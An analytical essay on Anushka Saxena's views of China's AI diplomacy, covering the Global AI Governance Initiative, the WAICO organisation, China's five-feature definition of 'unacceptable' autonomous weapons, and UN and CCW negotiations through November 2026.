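# Anushka Saxena on China's AI diplomacy and military AI

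## What Saxena has written about China and AI governance

Anushka Saxena is an Indian analyst of the Chinese military and an Associate Fellow in the Geostrategy Programme of the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru. According to the institution's page *Anushka Saxena*, she researches the Chinese armed forces and their reforms, relations between China and Taiwan, and India's foreign policy. She is also a doctoral scholar at the Manipal Academy of Higher Education and runs Eye on China, a weekly newsletter on Chinese policy and rhetoric. Her longer publications since 2023, listed on the institution's *Research* page, deal mostly with the India–China border, Taiwan, the South China Sea and the Chinese military command that faces India.

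A search of Saxena's work found no text devoted to China's Global AI Governance Initiative, to its position papers on military AI or to autonomous weapons. She has written on related subjects in a book review about AI and world power, a study of Chinese military drones, and reports on two security conferences. Xi Jinping announced the initiative, a statement of principles on AI, in October 2023. Chinese officials have since presented China as a leading voice for international rules on AI, including its military uses. Analysts disagree about whether these proposals commit Beijing to anything or mainly position it against the United States.

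### The PLA, autonomous weapons and the forums

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces, and it answers to the Communist Party. Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's modernization into three overlapping phases. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as mechanization, informatization (the spread of information technology) and intelligentization (building AI and other advanced technologies into defence). Xi urged the PLA to speed up intelligentization in his 2017 speech to the 19th Party Congress.

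Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on an exact definition, and small differences in wording greatly change which weapons count. The Takshashila Institution's *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms* uses a working definition that covers any system that can find, select and attack a target with lethal force without direct human intervention or final human authorisation. *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025), also from Takshashila, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can operate entirely without human intervention or oversight, and classes a system that needs human oversight as semi-autonomous. A drone that picks and strikes its own targets, but only while an operator watches and can stop it, meets the first definition but not the second.

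States discuss LAWS in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that dates from 2016. India chaired the group in 2017 and 2018, while its members were developing eleven guiding principles (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). States also discuss military AI outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea launched in The Hague in February 2023.

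### Two camps and the case for multilateral rules

Saxena's fullest statement on AI and world politics is *The Quest for Supremacy and Sagacity in AI* (Saxena 2023), a review of *Four Battlegrounds: Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre. Takshashila dates the review 14 October 2023, four days before Xi announced his initiative. Scharre's four battlegrounds are data, computing power, talent and institutions. Much of Saxena's material on China comes from his reporting, including his account of the surveillance system in Xinjiang and of 500 million facial recognition cameras across the country. She also relays his contrast between American and Chinese technology workers. In 2019 an employee of the American firm Clarifai wrote to her boss to protest the company's work for the Department of Defense, and a wider revolt in the industry followed.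 Scharre writes that Chinese employees who criticized their government that way would risk jail or worse.

Saxena's own argument starts from India's position. She reports Scharre's view that India and China cannot cooperate on military AI until they strengthen and deliver on their existing confidence-building measures. These measures, such as hotlines or advance notice of exercises, reduce the risk that one side misreads the other. Saxena calls this "easier said than done" because, she argues, China has been unwilling in recent years to negotiate with India's interests in mind. She gives no example of a failed negotiation, but a few lines earlier she mentions the June 2020 clash between Indian and Chinese troops in the Galwan Valley, and Indian readers would need little further evidence.

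Saxena reasons that if AI is now a tool for projecting power, India and China cannot build the necessary confidence on their own, and "a multilateral effort is required" to create global mechanisms for governing AI. In the meantime, she sees smaller efforts emerging. The Quad (India, the United States, Japan and Australia) has a cyber group and joint principles on cybersecurity, and in 2023 India and the United States concluded an initiative on critical and emerging technologies.

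Saxena writes that if rivalry with China is part of the reason for the India–US initiative, then the global AI ecosystem is splitting into "two large bins". China leads one, which appeals to authoritarian regimes, and democracies such as the United States and its allies lead the other. As further evidence, she cites an example from Scharre's book, in which Japan and the Netherlands supported American export controls on semiconductor technology bound for China.

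The two parts of this argument are in tension, because a multilateral mechanism needs members from both camps and every arrangement she lists belongs to one of them. She does not say what would lead China to join, or what it would have to accept as a member.

Her evidence for the split concerns chips and technology partnerships more than rules, and the record on rules was mixed even when she wrote. More than fifty states had endorsed the Call to Action from the first REAIM summit in February 2023, including both China and the United States, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore. Within three weeks of her review, both countries had also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Neither endorsed the document from the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, according to RSIS (2026). These texts are not binding, so a signature is weak evidence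 of cooperation. Still, the two countries, which lead her two camps, made the same choice each time, so her picture fits the trade in chips better than the diplomacy.

### How she reads Chinese security diplomacy

Saxena compares what Chinese diplomats say in public with what the PLA does. The clearest example is *China's Vision for Global Security*, a Takshashila Institution post she wrote after the June 2024 Shangri-La Dialogue, the annual gathering of defence ministers and officials in Singapore. She does not mention AI in the post, but discusses two Chinese speakers who gave different accounts of their country's policy.

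China's defence minister, Dong Jun, said that China preferred dialogue and that the United States was the one interfering in the region. The audience then asked him five questions, on topics including cybersecurity, the South China Sea and a newly formed PLA force, but he talked only about reunification with Taiwan. Questioners pointed out that the Chinese navy was behaving aggressively towards Philippine vessels while he called for disputes to be settled peacefully. They also asked twice what "immediate and concrete" steps China would take towards peace in Ukraine, and he didn't answer either time. Saxena concludes that China's security narratives are becoming "increasingly unconvincing and unpopular".

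Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told his panel that relations between great powers need not be zero-sum and that China sought cooperation with the United States. Saxena takes the difference between his view and Dong's as a sign of a real debate among current and former officials. This matters for judging Chinese proposals, because some of the people behind them may want cooperation for its own sake. She gives the point little weight, however, because Cui, unlike Dong, had retired.

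Saxena's only comment on a specific Chinese arms restriction is in her study of military drones, *China's Approach to Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicles and Drone Autonomy* (2023). On 31 July 2023 China announced export controls on long-range civilian drones, which Saxena describes as limits on sales to Russia and calls "a face-saving measure on the international stage". Beijing's stated position on the war in Ukraine was peace and stability, yet Russia had imported at least 37 Chinese drones, worth around $103,000, in the five months to April 2023. But she also expects the controls to add to the financial strain on China's drone-makers, who were already losing access to the Indian and American markets. A government's motive for accepting a limit therefore doesn't settle whether the limit has any effect, and this also applies to China's proposals on AI.

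Most of Saxena's drone study is about machines. It covers Chinese doctrine and policy, including the state's 2017 plan for AI, which names autonomous unmanned systems as a key technology and aims for swarms that can cooperate in a changing environment without human help. It also describes what Chinese firms have demonstrated. The state-owned conglomerate CETC flew swarms of 67 fixed-wing drones in 2016, 119 in 2017 and 200 by 2020. It also built a launcher for 48 drones that can serve as loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. Saxena lists reducing human intervention as one of the general uses of AI in drones, so that aircraft can make their own decisions in high-intensity situations.

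Saxena is careful about how far this had got by 2023. She quotes a Chinese industry report that rates the intelligence of the country's drones as "relatively low", with most of them remotely controlled or following a pre-set programme. The WJ-700, one of the more autonomous models, can check its own equipment and can take off and land at the press of a button, but a person supervises it throughout. An AI pilot beat human pilots in dogfights, but these were simulated. Her closest example to a LAWS is a 2019 demonstration by the firm Zhuhai Ziyan, in which a swarm could take off and make coordinated strikes on one operator's command. Whether the swarm counts as a LAWS depends on whether it or the operator chose the targets, which Saxena does not discuss. She also does not connect any of these systems with the talks in Geneva.

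An issue of Eye on China about the Xiangshan Forum, the security conference that China hosts in Beijing, touches on China's AI diplomacy. Saxena had remarked after Shangri-La that Chinese officials "created [their] own stage" where they lacked the final say, referring to press conferences in a hotel room; Xiangshan is a far larger stage. Her report on the September 2025 meeting, in *Ruminations & Ragers*, summarises what Chinese scholars said there or in interviews around it.

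Two of them spoke about AI. Chen Zhimin, a vice president of Fudan University, distinguished risks inside the models (design defects, biased data, reasoning that nobody can inspect) from risks in their use, such as crimes with deepfakes. He complained that a few developed countries and large companies hold most of the core technology, and that the many bodies now drafting AI rules do not coordinate. He said China had taken a "leading role" in response, citing a plan for AI capacity-building that it put forward in September 2024, with sovereign equality as the first of its five principles. Song Haitao, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, called for "global cooperation and joint governance" of military AI, then immediately praised the technology's ability to give commanders precise awareness of every domain of war.

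Saxena calls Chen's tone pessimistic but otherwise presents both men's views without comment, which is unusual for her. In the same issue, she interjects that a professor from China's National Defense University, who had been talking about the Second World War, seemed to be preparing the rhetorical ground for future Chinese wars. She makes no similar remark about Song's pairing of joint rules with military advantage, though one would fit. Her silence could reflect agreement, doubt or lack of space, so it isn't evidence of her position.

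### The strategic and the substantive reading

Other analysts' views of the AI proposals fall roughly into two groups. One group thinks the proposals mainly serve China's rivalry with the United States. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published by an Australian defence think tank, calls Beijing's efforts to shape AI norms "largely self-serving" and argues that they aim to help China catch up on the technology and export illiberal values. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, by American researchers, focuses instead on what the Chinese framework leaves out. The framework puts sovereignty and cooperation between states first and makes no commitment to freedom of expression or access to information.

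China's proposed nuclear treaty shows how a proposal can work as a weapon in this sense. The five recognised nuclear powers would promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States protects its allies in Europe and Asia partly by keeping that option open, so signing would unsettle those alliances, and Takshashila Institution's *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) argues that Beijing knows this. China gets credit for proposing disarmament, while the United States looks like the obstacle, especially to governments in the Global South. The Takshashila post finds "a similar duality" in what China says about AI, where officials promise human control over weapons while the PLA pursues faster, more automated targeting.

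On the substantive reading, the proposals express real concerns and could support binding rules. The best evidence for this comes from outside diplomacy. Leading Chinese computer scientists and policy advisers began publicly discussing the dangers of advanced AI around 2020, and some started technical work on countermeasures, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). Wen Gao, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Such research is not aimed at delegates in Geneva or New York, so it is harder to dismiss as messaging. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang reports growing concern in Beijing about "cross-domain entanglement", in which new technologies blur the line between traditional and newer kinds of warfare.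 A state with that worry has a selfish reason to want limits, which makes its support for them more likely to last.

Official statements point the same way. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, collects several, including China's support for an international institution under the UN to govern AI. In May 2026 CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported a Chinese speaker's support for rules on military AI and "eventually legally binding frameworks". CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance*, by scholars at Tsinghua University, describes the 2023 initiative as the "normative foundation" of China's approach. These sources are weaker evidence than the scientists' papers, because more official statements will not persuade a reader who doubts Beijing's sincerity, and "eventually" sets no date.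 The argument also has a gap, because a government can fear a runaway general AI and still be unwilling to give up autonomous drones.

A weakness of the strategic reading is that it is hard to disprove. Great powers rarely propose rules that hurt them, so almost any Chinese proposal can be made to fit. The two readings lead to different predictions only when a rule would require China to give up something it wants. If Beijing accepted such a rule and let others verify its compliance, that would be evidence against the strategic reading.

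Saxena's view of Chinese security diplomacy in general is closer to the strategic reading, and her doubts about China as a negotiating partner go back at least to the Scharre review. She differs from the harder versions of the strategic reading in thinking that global AI governance needs a multilateral effort and that the disagreement among Chinese officials is real. Her verdicts, such as "face-saving" and "unconvincing," concern Taiwan, Ukraine, drone exports and the border with India, and in these texts she has not extended them to China's proposals on AI.

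## The Global AI Governance Initiative and the rivalry with the United States

Xi announced the initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of governments that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It contains eleven recommendations, most of them about what countries or developers "should" do. None sets a deadline, lets one state inspect another or imposes a penalty.

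The first recommendation is that AI should be "people-centered" and increase human wellbeing, which no government would dispute. The others differ in who would have to act differently if states followed them.

| Subject | What China proposes | Who would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever a country's size or social system; no exclusive groups or coercive measures that obstruct others | Mainly the United States, because of its chip controls |
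| Open source | Countries share AI knowledge and release technology on open-source terms | American firms with closed models, and China where it blocks foreign platforms |
| Sovereignty | Suppliers of AI obey local law; nobody uses AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other states | Exporters and governments in both countries |
| Privacy and bias | Developers protect personal data and avoid discrimination by ethnicity or belief | China above all, because of its surveillance in Xinjiang |
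| Risk testing | Testing by level of risk; AI stays under human control | Developers everywhere |
| Military use | All countries, "especially major countries", take a "prudent and responsible attitude" | Both, though the clause names no specific act |
| The UN | Talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI; a larger voice for developing countries | Mainly the United States and its allies, who also work through the G7 and the OECD |

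The initiative's most pointed clauses are those on access, in which China opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The text does not name the United States, but readers in 2023 would have thought of its limits on chip sales. The same words would also apply to some of China's own conduct. The Strategist points out that Beijing has turned trade, data and access to rare earths into matters of national security.

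The clauses on privacy and discrimination would be the hardest for China to follow, but it has endorsed such principles before. In 2021 it signed a UNESCO declaration that called for an end to mass surveillance. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, notes that this pledge would have banned China's own practices. A government can accept a demanding clause with little consequence if nobody checks whether it complies. The initiative also gives governments a general way to avoid its demands, since it calls for decisions by consensus and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries".

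The military clause is a single sentence at the end of a paragraph about terrorists and criminals. It does not mention weapons or targeting. The demand for human control appears in the clause on research and development, and China sets out its position on weapons in separate papers.

### The chip controls and the Bletchley summit

On 17 October 2023, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on advanced chips for China, including the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American rules. Xi announced the initiative the next day, and International Business Times reported the two events together.

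The gap was even shorter than the dates suggest. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is time-stamped 13:52 on 18 October and refers to Xi's speech "this morning". It was still Tuesday evening in Washington when he spoke. Governments do not normally draft and clear an eleven-point policy in a few hours, so the new rules are very unlikely to have prompted the initiative.

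American controls in general are a more plausible influence. The United States first imposed broad restrictions on chip sales to China in October 2022. A month later, Huang reports, China submitted a paper on AI ethics in Geneva that denounced "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". In July 2023 its ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony. China had therefore been making this complaint for at least eleven months before it appeared in the initiative.

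The Bletchley summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November, is harder to rule out as a motive. Huang calls the timing "striking", since the G7 countries were also about to resume their talks on AI. Publishing first let China go to Bletchley with its own position. But the Belt and Road Forum, held on 17 and 18 October, gave Xi the audience of developing countries he had already been courting. In August he had proposed an AI study group for BRICS, the bloc then made up of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The forum's schedule explains the date about as well as the summit does.

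The timing is some evidence of the audience Beijing wanted, but very little evidence of its sincerity. A government would want its proposals in circulation before a major summit whether it feared advanced AI or only wanted prestige.

Huang finds that the Initiative contains less general language about ethics than the 2022 paper and more about testing, misuse and risk. Sovereignty had also become a separate principle. The official English version used "security" where earlier statements had used "safety", although the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. Huang reads these changes as a move towards practical concerns, and thinks the clauses on risk gave Western governments something they could discuss with China without giving up their own principles.

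China promoted the initiative quickly. Its UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General on 23 October. In the same week as the Bletchley summit, an official of China's internet regulator proposed using it to guide technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. He also suggested including it in international exchanges, holding discussions about it and publicising it.

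### From a statement to an organisation

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, by consensus, a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI to development and national sovereignty. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes how China and Zambia then led a "Group of Friends" of some eighty countries and UN entities, which holds seminars on building AI capacity. Basu argues that Beijing once relied on exporting equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems, and now also wants to shape the rules.

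Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its thirteen points cover safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and it calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the conference, but gave few details of how it would work.

A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai. Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos were among the first signatories. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, followed on 30 and 31 July, according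 to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to a foreign ministry spokesman cited by Cao and Sun (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

According to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*, no Western country joined the organization at its launch. That fits Saxena's picture of two AI camps, but "authoritarian" is a poor label for China's camp because Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which are democracies, also joined.

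WAICO is not yet operating. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, making China the first member to do so, and the spokesman was still talking about getting the body started. Its two organs will be a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Neither the ministry's announcement nor Xinhua's reports on the agreement give a budget.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization plans to work mostly on development. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, also for Xinhua, list three priorities: training and joint research for developing countries, matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. They add that membership will not place "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on any country's AI development. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation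 Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, also lists common technical standards and support for open-source software. The founding agreement includes safety as an aim, but none of these accounts describes a power to test models, investigate accidents or inspect laboratories, and none mentions military AI.

WAICO also fits poorly with the 2023 text, in which China backed talks "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes that WAICO is outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Basu, who wrote before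 the signing, expected China to build agreement among WAICO's members first and then use it to coordinate their positions at the UN.

Xi announced WAICO's creation on 17 July 2026, when he attended Shanghai's annual AI conference in person for the first time. He said AI must always remain under human control, and called for a larger role for the UN and rules based on consensus. Most of his specific offers were to developing countries. China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and would set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. A thousand places a year is few for so many countries, so the centres may matter more if China builds them.

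Developing countries have their own reasons to accept. Chinese equipment is often cheaper and easier to deploy than Western alternatives, and Basu notes that many of these governments want to work with China, the EU and the United States at once. In May 2026 he wrote that they had not backed Beijing's new institution. The July signatures made that statement out of date, but his broader point still holds, because a government can join WAICO for the training without adopting China's views on censorship or rights.

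### How the two readings explain the record

The Strategist argues that Xi's call for openness is a strategic response to China's needs. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says that China wants access to foreign models, talent, chips and research because "that is what it needs at this stage". Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", which the article interprets as an attack on American export controls.

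The design of WAICO is better evidence for this reading than anything in the speech. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and recruited its members. Officials have described its work as training, trade and technical standards, and have promised not to constrain anyone unnecessarily. They have not described a shared system for testing models or reporting accidents, which one would expect if fear of losing control of AI were driving Chinese diplomacy.

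A defender of the substantive reading can reply that China needed members first, and that few developing countries would join a body that mainly restricted a technology they hardly have. The defender can also point to what Chinese leaders keep saying about AI's risks. In the same July speech, MIRI notes, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", including monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In his 2023 speech to the Security Council, Zhang Jun complained about small clubs, but he also wanted people to have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores.

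These warnings do little for the campaign against chip controls and may hurt it. If AI could escape human control, that is a reason to slow its development, and Washington could cite it to defend limits on China's supply of chips. A government interested only in access to chips would do better to describe AI as safe. Someone who sees the warnings as strategic could reply that they take little effort and make the speaker look responsible, especially while the United States is playing down the subject.

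China's signature at Bletchley is stronger evidence for the substantive side. An American ally hosted the summit outside the UN, two weeks after China had condemned exclusive groups. Beijing could have called Bletchley one of those groups and stayed away, but it signed a declaration that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and best addressed through cooperation. However, the declaration imposed no duties, and China wanted to be invited, since its complaint was about exclusion. The signature shows that Beijing will discuss AI safety in a forum it does not control, but not that it will accept limits there.

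The Strategist article suggests that China's AI diplomacy could struggle to win support, as did the treaty against weapons in space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. Few countries supported the treaty, and even those that had argued for binding rules did not. WAICO has already attracted more support, but the comparison is uneven because the treaty would have restricted its parties, while WAICO has so far promised not to restrict its members.

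American policy makes the two readings harder to tell apart. Basu recalls Vice President JD Vance telling the Paris summit in February 2025 that the priority was to win the AI race and that safety concerns were a hindrance. On diplomacy, the administration's AI plan goes no further than countering Chinese influence in international bodies. While Washington shows so little interest in a binding agreement, Beijing can call for one, whether or not it is sincere, without much risk of having to sign it.

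Decisions by WAICO's Council could still test the strategic reading. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, considers the possibility that the organisation will produce legally binding principles without a separate treaty. Technical standards suited to Chinese products would fit the strategic reading, but it could not easily explain binding rules on testing advanced models if other members were free to check China's own laboratories. Such rules would be a concession by China that others could verify.

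## China's position on autonomous weapons at the UN and at summits

China set out its general position on military AI in December 2021, in a paper for the Sixth Review Conference of the CCW, a meeting held every five years where the treaty's members decide what to do next. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the paper as *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). Under eight headings, from strategic security to international cooperation, China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to develop military AI prudently, stop seeking "absolute military advantage", and never use the technology to start a war or pursue hegemony. It also asks them to train operators, treat a human as ultimately responsible, and avoid fielding immature technology.

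China says weapons "must be under human control", but it asks only for "efforts" to ensure that a person can suspend a weapon at any time. A government could therefore claim to have made the effort even if its drones fly beyond radio range, where no one could suspend them.

The paper doesn't define autonomous weapons or list weapons that states should give up. China calls for a "universal international regime" without saying whether it would be binding or how anyone would check compliance. The paper doesn't cover nuclear command or what the PLA itself will or won't do. Under the final heading, China objects to "overstretching the notion of national security" and to "man-made barriers" in science, a complaint familiar from its civilian AI diplomacy. China made this complaint here ten months before the first broad American chip controls, so it can't have begun as a response to them.

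The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* concludes that Beijing wanted to look like a responsible international player. That is plausible, since China's paper was so general that almost any government could accept it. China's next paper was much more specific.

### The five features of an "unacceptable" weapon

In July 2022, China produced a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (China 2022). The paper proposed limiting the talks to platforms that carry a lethal payload and use their autonomy in the "killing chain", the sequence of steps from observing a target to striking it. This would exclude even a fully autonomous reconnaissance drone.

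China proposes that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by treaty and regulate "acceptable" ones. A weapon must have "all of the five" features in China's definition to count as unacceptable.

A loitering munition might carry an explosive warhead and search for armoured vehicles. When its software recognises one, it dives without human approval. An operator watches on a screen and can call it back until the last few seconds.

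| Feature | China's description | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficient lethal charge and the means to deliver it | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Probably not, because the operator can step in |
| Impossibility of termination | Once it has started, nobody can stop it | No, because the operator can recall it |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it looks for armoured vehicles |
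| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, because engineers fixed its software before launch |

The munition clearly has only one of the five features. The recall link alone would take it outside the ban, even though a machine selects the target. It could mistake a bus for a troop carrier and still not be "unacceptable" under China's definition. Under the broader of the two Takshashila definitions, it would count as a LAWS because no human approves the strike.

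If the enemy jams the radio link and the munition carries on, nobody can control or stop it. It then has three of the features, but it still falls outside the definition because it looks for particular targets and doesn't learn. If its designers had programmed it to attack anything that moves, it would have four, but it would still fall outside the definition because its software doesn't change in the field.

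So the ban would cover only a lethal weapon that nobody can stop, that attacks regardless of target and that develops in ways its makers did not expect. Few commanders would want one, since it could attack their own troops. The law of war already forbids much of this. The UN General Assembly reaffirmed in its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law.

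A weapon can also fall into neither group. An acceptable weapon stays under human control, and people can suspend it at any time. The jammed munition doesn't meet that definition, but it also lacks two of the features that would make it unacceptable. China does not explain what states should do about such a weapon. This matters because heavy jamming gives armies a reason to build weapons that keep attacking after they lose contact.

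China says the features "include but not limited to" these five, which leaves room to add more. If a weapon must have every feature on the list to be banned, each addition narrows the ban. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, calls the line "remarkably narrow" and finds that China kept it unchanged through the GGE's 2025 sessions. He thinks it leaves room for weapons that a person supervises without approving each attack. He also sees a problem with blame, because commanders are legally expected to answer for unlawful strikes, but it is hard to establish who decided on a strike when the software chose the target and the operator merely failed to object.

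China's rules for the acceptable group would demand more of the PLA. If a treaty required that humans control every autonomous weapon and be able to suspend it at any time, the jammed munition would violate it. But China wants countries to "decide on their own specific measures" for this group, so the rules would be voluntary for many weapons, and the binding part of the proposal would cover hardly any.

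### The case for a narrow ban

China defends its approach by arguing that the technology behind LAWS also has civilian uses, so broader talks would lead to more disagreement between governments and be less likely to achieve anything. It also argues that general prohibitions could weaken a country's legitimate defences. China cites the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which states added to the CCW in 1995, as a precedent. That protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not other military lasers. China, Russia and the United States have all joined it.

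This argument has some force. The CCW works by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol. A broad treaty without the major military powers would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons. If all of those powers joined a narrower treaty, it would at least prohibit some of the weapons, and states could widen it later.

Even a narrow ban may not get the votes. In November 2026 Russia refused to accept the words "prohibitions and restrictions" in a mandate for further talks, before anyone had settled what those prohibitions would cover. China has not pushed its idea very hard. Mako saw no new Chinese working papers in the GGE consultations by early 2026, and a government that wanted a ban soon would probably have circulated a draft. A ban on weapons nobody wants could also make other autonomous weapons look approved.

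China could make its proposal much more demanding while keeping its list. If lethality and one other feature were enough for a ban, the jammed munition would be banned and the recallable one would stay legal, at least when its operator is in control. Such a ban would significantly restrict any army preparing to fight under heavy jamming, so proposing it would better indicate what China is willing to give up.

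### Votes in New York and talks in Geneva

In October 2025 a Chinese delegate told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that Beijing supports negotiating a binding instrument on LAWS "when the conditions are mature". According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), states should first agree on a working characterisation of the weapons and on the scope of the rules. The condition has no deadline, and because the CCW decides by consensus, China can decide for itself whether it has been met.

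A month later, China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW's annual meeting called the convention the "most appropriate forum" for LAWS and asked for progress "as soon as possible". It mentioned neither a binding instrument on LAWS nor human control. The omission may mean little, since the paper is short and also covers landmines, and Chinese diplomats were using the phrase about human control again by February 2026.

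China's votes have been as cautious as its statements. It abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in 2023, which passed the First Committee by 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. India was one of the five against, and the United States neither opposed the text nor abstained. China abstained again in December 2024, when the vote was 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

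On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted a third resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). China abstained, along with Iran, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and three others. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the states that voted against, including the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea.

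China's preference for the CCW could explain its 2024 abstention, because that resolution created a new forum for the subject under UN auspices. It explains the 2025 abstention less well. The 2025 resolution also encouraged wider exchanges among states, but it mainly asked CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", which would have China's preferred forum working towards a treaty that China says it wants. The most likely objection is to the word "negotiations", since Beijing does not think the conditions are mature.

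The Assembly also voted that day, by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI in general. The United States voted against the resolution, while China neither opposed it nor abstained. China is therefore more willing than the United States to talk about military AI, but it has not voted for any of the three resolutions on autonomous weapons.

The GGE met twice in 2026, from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September, to finish a draft that its Dutch chair had been revising since 2024. By the end, 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, had said they would negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Those 70 are a majority of the CCW's members, but its rules do not allow decisions by majority.

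Automated Decision Research also counted how often each country spoke. In March, Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke at least ten times. The group counts 26 countries as most active but names only 25, and China is not among those named. In September, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more by the last morning. China has a great deal at stake in these talks but seems to have left most of the arguing to others.

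On 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines LAWS, according to an AFP report carried by Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots accuses the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the agreement. Even a weakened definition matters to China's position, because Beijing said countries must agree on what a LAWS is and on the scope of the rules before they negotiate a treaty. The scope remained open.

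### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates spent the week in informal meetings. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority supported it early in the week and that about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

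By Thursday evening the key words were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday somebody suggested a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. During the night this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still contained an offer to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

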